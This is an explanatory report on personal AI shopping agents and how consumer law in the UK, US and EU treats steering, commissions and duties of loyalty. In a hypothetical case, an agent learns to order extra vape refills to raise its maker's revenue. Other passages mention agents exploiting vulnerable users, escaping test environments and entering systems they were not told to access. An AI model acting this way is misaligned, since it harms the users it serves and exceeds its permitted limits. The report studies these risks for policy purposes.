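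Until someone runs such a study, a design that doesn't need the user's constant attention is safer. An agent could buy groceries within a spending cap without asking, and check with the user only about a new seller, an unusual price or an order close to the cap. With fewer questions, the user would be more likely to think about each one. Software that makes the agent check its own evidence before buying, like the tool that Li and colleagues tested, also works when the user is distracted.

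### Checking a promise not to optimise for engagement

Outsiders can test whether a model follows some published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) turns statements from companies' own guidelines into test prompts and uses AI models to judge the replies. Across 16 models from six developers, it found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. This method suits rules about behaviour, such as telling the user about a sponsor. It is less suited to a promise not to optimise for engagement, which concerns how the company builds the product, because a friendly reply looks much the same whether the company trained the model to help people or to keep them talking.

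An investigator would therefore need to see the rewards the company used in training, including the data behind any reward model. The names of the rewards wouldn't be enough, because a reward that sounds like a measure of satisfaction, such as Meta's "Love Reactions", can also predict which users return.

The investigator would also need to know how the company decides which version to release, because a company can optimise for engagement without using it as a reward in training. Suppose it trains 20 versions of an agent for helpfulness alone, tests them on users and releases the one with the highest retention. If the versions' effects on retention follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Repeating this with each update would steadily push the product toward higher retention, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never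 trained a model on engagement.

Other parts of the product can be designed to increase engagement even if the model isn't. The investigator would have to examine the model's standing instructions, the software that decides when to send unrequested suggestions, and the rules for ranking sellers. OpenAI notes that users may not know about instructions that it or a developer adds to a conversation. Contracts with sellers would show any commissions, and staff targets would show whether anyone earns a bonus for longer sessions or more orders.

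With access to the product's users, the investigator could then run a randomised trial. One group might receive unrequested suggestions and the other none, while both used the same model under the same limits. If the suggestions raised spending and use but not people's later satisfaction with what they bought, the company would struggle to defend them as a service. To detect targeting, the trial would need to keep memory on and report results for vulnerable users separately. It would also need to be repeated after major updates, since a new training reward or a different release test could change the agent even if the company's published promise stayed the same.

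## Consumer law and proposed duties of loyalty

Consumer law applies to a company's agent even if the company changes its own rules for it. British and American regulators hold a company responsible for what its agent does. Responsibility is easiest to assign when a shop uses an agent to deal with its own customers. With a personal agent, the user who gave the instruction, the company that built the agent and the company that sold the product can each blame the others for a bad purchase.

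*AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, calls the application of UK consumer law to these products "uncertain and untested". PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) treats liability for harm to consumers as a wide-open question.

### What UK regulators expect

The CMA published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) on 9 March, alongside its research on agentic AI. The guidance tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the law behind it is. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and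 impact on consumers* (2026) explains that the CMA's direct enforcement powers cover conduct by AI agents just as they cover conduct by people.

Most of the guidance concerns agents that work for a shop, for example by processing refunds. The example closest to a personal agent is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects such a service to disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links it has with suppliers.

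In its research, the CMA adds that an agent which steers, pressures or misleads consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is probably breaking the law. It lists "hidden incentives or biased recommendations" among the legal risks of a hypothetical agent that manages a person's shopping, subscriptions and finances. The CMA's suggested safeguards include training the agent to disclose its incentives, requiring confirmation for high-risk actions, keeping audit logs, and making clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions.

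These documents came out before Muse and dots. On 30 October 2026, the CMA added a notice to its research page about a new joint statement by the four DRCF regulators. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out the regulators' current work, how they will cooperate, and how existing legal frameworks apply to personal agents. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers about this work and what it expects of firms that bring these agents to market.

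Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, and the CMA (2026) issued a statement the same day with more specific expectations for makers of personal agents:

- The marketing, the terms and conditions, and the agent's actual behaviour must be consistent with one another.
- Users must learn about risks and limitations when they sign up, and get the right information at the right time while using the agent.
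- Users must be able to control easily what the agent can access and how much it does alone.
- The terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

The last point would make it hard to defend a rule like Target's, which treats every order by its shopping assistant as authorised by the customer. The CMA had spent several weeks discussing Muse with Meta, which changed its terms to make them fairer. The CMA didn't say which terms changed, and the discussions continue. It has also opened a form for people to report their experiences with agents, which may produce some of the complaint data that researchers lack.

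The CMA also wants makers to put customers' interests "at the heart of design". It bases this on the ordinary requirements of fairness and good faith rather than on a duty of loyalty, and it doesn't tell makers to give up commission.

The maximum fine is a poor guide to what companies pay. For a company with a turnover of £1 billion, the maximum of 10% is £100 million. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA imposed a little over £11.8 million in fines across all its cases between April and mid-October 2026, and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. By then, 18 months after its new powers took effect, it had opened 20 investigations under them.

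Financial products come under stricter rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for agents in financial services in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November. The FCA addressed these expectations to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. O'Hanlon reports that the FCA told firms to communicate transparently (*FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, 2026), and that six days later it said agents need clear limits and gave examples of good and poor practice (*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

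Firms that the FCA regulates already have a Consumer Duty to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. This duty goes further than a ban on misleading people, but it isn't a full duty of loyalty because firms may still profit from what they sell. The Consumer Duty could cover a regulated firm's agent that recommends a payday loan, but not an agent that buys shoes.

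### The American position

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, set out his position on agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, his position is that companies are responsible for their agents under existing law. Ferguson doesn't want new laws until product liability and consumer protection law have proved insufficient.

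Ferguson objects to describing agents as if they were people because he thinks companies use such language to avoid liability. He compares an agent to a tool and argues that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody asks what to do about the tool. The comparison works well when a retailer tells its agent to mislead customers, but less well for a personal agent, whose maker may have told it to favor products that pay commission. An investigator then has to find out whether the user's request or the maker's instruction led to the purchase.

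Ferguson says audit trails show what really happened. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need tamper-proof records of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. Such records would establish whether a user approved an order, but they would be less useful for detecting steering, because a preference acquired in training might not appear in the log of any single purchase.

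Ferguson's record suggests he would want proof of harm before acting. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. He argued that a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't avoid, and that other people's possible misuse of a general tool wasn't enough. The FTC cancelled the order in 2025, after he became chair. A company that trained its own agent to favour products that earn commission couldn't blame other people's misuse, but the FTC would still have to prove such an injury unless it could prove deception.

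The FTC has begun one investigation of agents, into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluation organisation METR. The reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites list safety controls, the handling of consumer data and agents that got out of test environments as its subjects, but don't list steering.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed going further. His draft AI AGENT Act, published on 30 June 2026, would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Warner said that "AI agents must be accountable to the people they serve". The text creates no obligations because it is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill.

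### European rules

The European Union has no special duty of loyalty for AI agents either, but several existing laws apply to steering. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices and requires companies to disclose payments for higher search rankings. Regulators normally ask how a practice would affect an average consumer, or an average member of a vulnerable group. That test suits an advertisement that everyone sees, but a personal agent could exploit one user's weakness while treating everyone else well, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission accepted that regulators could judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the single person it targeted.

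The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An agent that used such techniques to drive someone into serious debt might break this rule, but one that cost its user a few euros a month probably wouldn't.

Users also have a remedy that doesn't require proof of manipulation. Consumers in the EU and the UK can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 EU law has required online sellers to provide a button for this. The right has exceptions, such as some sealed hygiene products once opened, and users have to notice the purchase in time to cancel.

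The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a final text, which often takes more than a year. For now, complaints about personal agents fall under existing laws.

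### Three legal tools applied to one agent

These laws and proposals use three main tools: bans on deception and unfairness, disclosure of commercial interests, and a duty of loyalty. Their differences are clearest when the product is lawful and the user asked for it.

Suppose an adult tells a personal agent, "Don't let me run out of vape refills." The refills cost £12 a pack, and the agent's maker earns a 10% commission. The user would normally buy three packs a month, but the agent has learned that ordering early raises revenue, so it buys five. The user then vapes more because there are more refills in the house.

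| | Three packs a month | Five packs a month | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | £36.00 | £60.00 | £24.00 |
| Maker earns | £3.60 | £6.00 | £2.40 |

**A ban on deception and unfairness** applies easily if the agent lies, for example by claiming the refills are about to sell out. It could also apply if the maker hides its commission or makes the instruction hard to cancel. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims, brought under existing law, that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

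The case is much harder if the agent says nothing false and the user can cancel with one tap. The test in UK and EU law is mostly whether a practice led a consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Here the user made one decision, to give the instruction, and the agent made all the later ones. A regulator could argue that the user wouldn't have given the instruction, or would have cancelled it, if they had known how the agent chose its dates. That argument seems reasonable, but it stretches a test designed for people who do their own buying.

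Under American law, the injury must be substantial, and £24 a month is small for one person, although the FTC can add up small losses across many customers. The injury must also be one that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the maker would argue that anyone can cancel an instruction. The FTC's best answer would be that people can't avoid a problem they have no reason to suspect.

The harm to health is even harder to address under consumer law. The CMA's warning about steering refers to consumers' economic interests, and the user paid a fair price for refills that worked as described. A regulator could more easily challenge the two extra packs as unwanted spending than as a cause of extra vaping.

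If the maker disclosed that it earns £1.20 on each pack, the user might choose another agent or set a fixed quantity. But disclosure leaves the maker's incentive unchanged, and labels on sponsored products had little effect in the experiments described earlier. Disclosure is even less effective under a standing instruction, because the user may read it in January and not look at it again while the agent keeps ordering.

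More specific information might help. The agent could report each month that it had bought five packs, up from three, and that its maker had earned £6. The user could then see both the change in behaviour and the conflict of interest. But someone addicted to nicotine may read the report, regret the total and leave the instruction in place.

A duty of loyalty would address the commission directly. The maker would have to keep its own interest from influencing the order dates, and a strict version would make it give up the commission. As in the earlier shoe example, a regulator enforcing the strict version wouldn't have to prove harm.

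The law already imposes duties of loyalty on some human agents, but makers of AI agents may not owe them. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* points out that AI tools have no legal personality and asks whether they are "agents" in the legal sense. If they aren't, any duty has to fall on a person or company, and a court would have to find that the maker had taken it on.

The UK Supreme Court's August 2025 ruling in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* shows how uncertain that would be. The court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commission from the lenders, owed those customers no fiduciary duty. The dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars and had never undertaken to put customers first. One customer still won on the separate ground that his credit agreement was unfair, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large.

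A shop's own AI assistant resembles the car dealer, since customers know that the shop wants to sell. The maker of a personal agent differs if it sells none of the products and advertises that the agent works for the user. A court might treat that advertising as an undertaking of loyalty, but the maker could try to disclaim it in its terms. Warner's proposal would settle the question by statute in the United States.

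Even a strict duty of loyalty doesn't prevent harmful use when the maker has no conflict of interest. For example, if the maker earns no commission and the user asks for exactly five packs a month, the user vapes just as much.

| How the agent comes to buy five packs | Ban on deception and unfairness | Disclosure | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| It falsely says that stock is running out | Applies | Doesn't correct the lie | Applies |
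| It orders early and hides the commission | Probably applies | Applies | Applies |
| It orders early but has disclosed the commission | Uncertain | Maker has complied | Applies |
| The user asks for five and the maker earns nothing extra | Doesn't apply | Nothing to disclose | Doesn't apply unless it includes a duty to protect the user's health |

The case in the last row requires other kinds of law, such as age limits, taxes and restrictions on the product itself. An agent could also offer the user a limit or a waiting period, but none of the three tools would require the user to accept one.

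### Amazon, Perplexity and the right to bring an agent

A duty of loyalty is of little use to a customer if shops block the agent that owes it. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether an agent that has a customer's permission to access their account also needs the shop's permission.

Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025 over Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon argued that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and passed itself off as an ordinary browser. Perplexity answered that the agent acts on the customer's instructions and should have the same access as the customer.

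In March 2026, the judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed because Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily paused the injunction about a week later. Neither ruling was a final decision on who can authorise an agent.

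Part of the case rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm argued in Senate testimony that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents, because those laws require a person to access a computer intentionally. That requirement is a serious obstacle when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter. It matters less for Comet, which Perplexity designed to use shopping sites, so the argument over Comet is mainly about permission.

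Shops have legitimate reasons to control agents' access. They have to deal with returns when an agent orders the wrong thing, and an agent using a customer's password can look much like a thief. But a shop that sells advertising also gains from keeping customers on pages where they see sponsored products. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so excluding outside agents would leave its customers to choose between that assistant and doing the shopping themselves.

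In the vape example, a user might switch to an agent that takes no commission and keeps a record of their goal to cut down. If the shop blocks that agent, the user can still buy refills there, but without the agent's help in buying fewer.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would address some of the shops' concerns, but it would also make agents easier to block. It would therefore protect users' choice only if shops had to admit every agent that met the same published conditions. The full name of Warner's draft includes the words "Access" and "Nondiscriminatory Transfer". A registry of trusted agents could let shops check which agents were requesting access.

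The CMA is also concerned that people may stay with an agent they no longer trust if they can't move their preferences and the agent's memory to another provider. It favours open technical standards and common approaches to permissions and logging, so that agents can work across different companies' services.

### Objections to new duties

The most common objection is cost. Testing an agent, keeping records and having people review its decisions all cost money, and an agent may earn only pennies on each order. The CMA argues that heavy-handed, sweeping regulation could "stymie innovation and stunt growth". A ban on commission would also remove income that can pay for free agents. Makers might then charge everyone a subscription, and the people who most need help finding cheaper products might be the least able to afford one.

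Critics can also object that loyalty is too vague. A user may want low prices, fast delivery and few interruptions, and an agent can't always provide all three. A court could later decide that the agent should have given more weight to price, so its maker would struggle to know in advance whether it was complying. A narrower rule, such as a ban on letting commission affect the timing of repeat orders, would be clearer, but a company could obey it and still let commission affect which brand the agent buys. Legislators could combine a general duty with a list of practices that always break it, as the EU does for unfair commercial practices.

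Whether a duty of loyalty is paternalistic depends on what it requires. If it requires makers to protect users from harm, a maker that fears lawsuits may block its agent from ordering vape refills, alcohol or a large takeaway for adults who want them. If it only forbids makers from putting their own interests first, the agent can place these orders as long as commission played no part. The narrower duty is easier to justify, but it does not prevent harm that comes from the user's own wishes. Legislators who want to prevent that harm would need to defend the restriction openly instead of presenting it as loyalty.

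New duties may also favour large companies. Ferguson warns against listening only to established firms about how the government should regulate them. Meta could spend weeks discussing its terms with the CMA before launching Muse, but a company with five employees might struggle to do the same. A federal registry could also favour large companies if joining it required expensive audits, especially if shops refused to deal with unregistered agents.

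A ban on conflicts of interest could burden large platforms more than small companies. A small company that earns money only from subscriptions has no advertisers or sellers to separate from its agent, while a large platform might have to reorganise part of its business. A duty that required elaborate paperwork would therefore be harder on small firms than one that prohibited commission.
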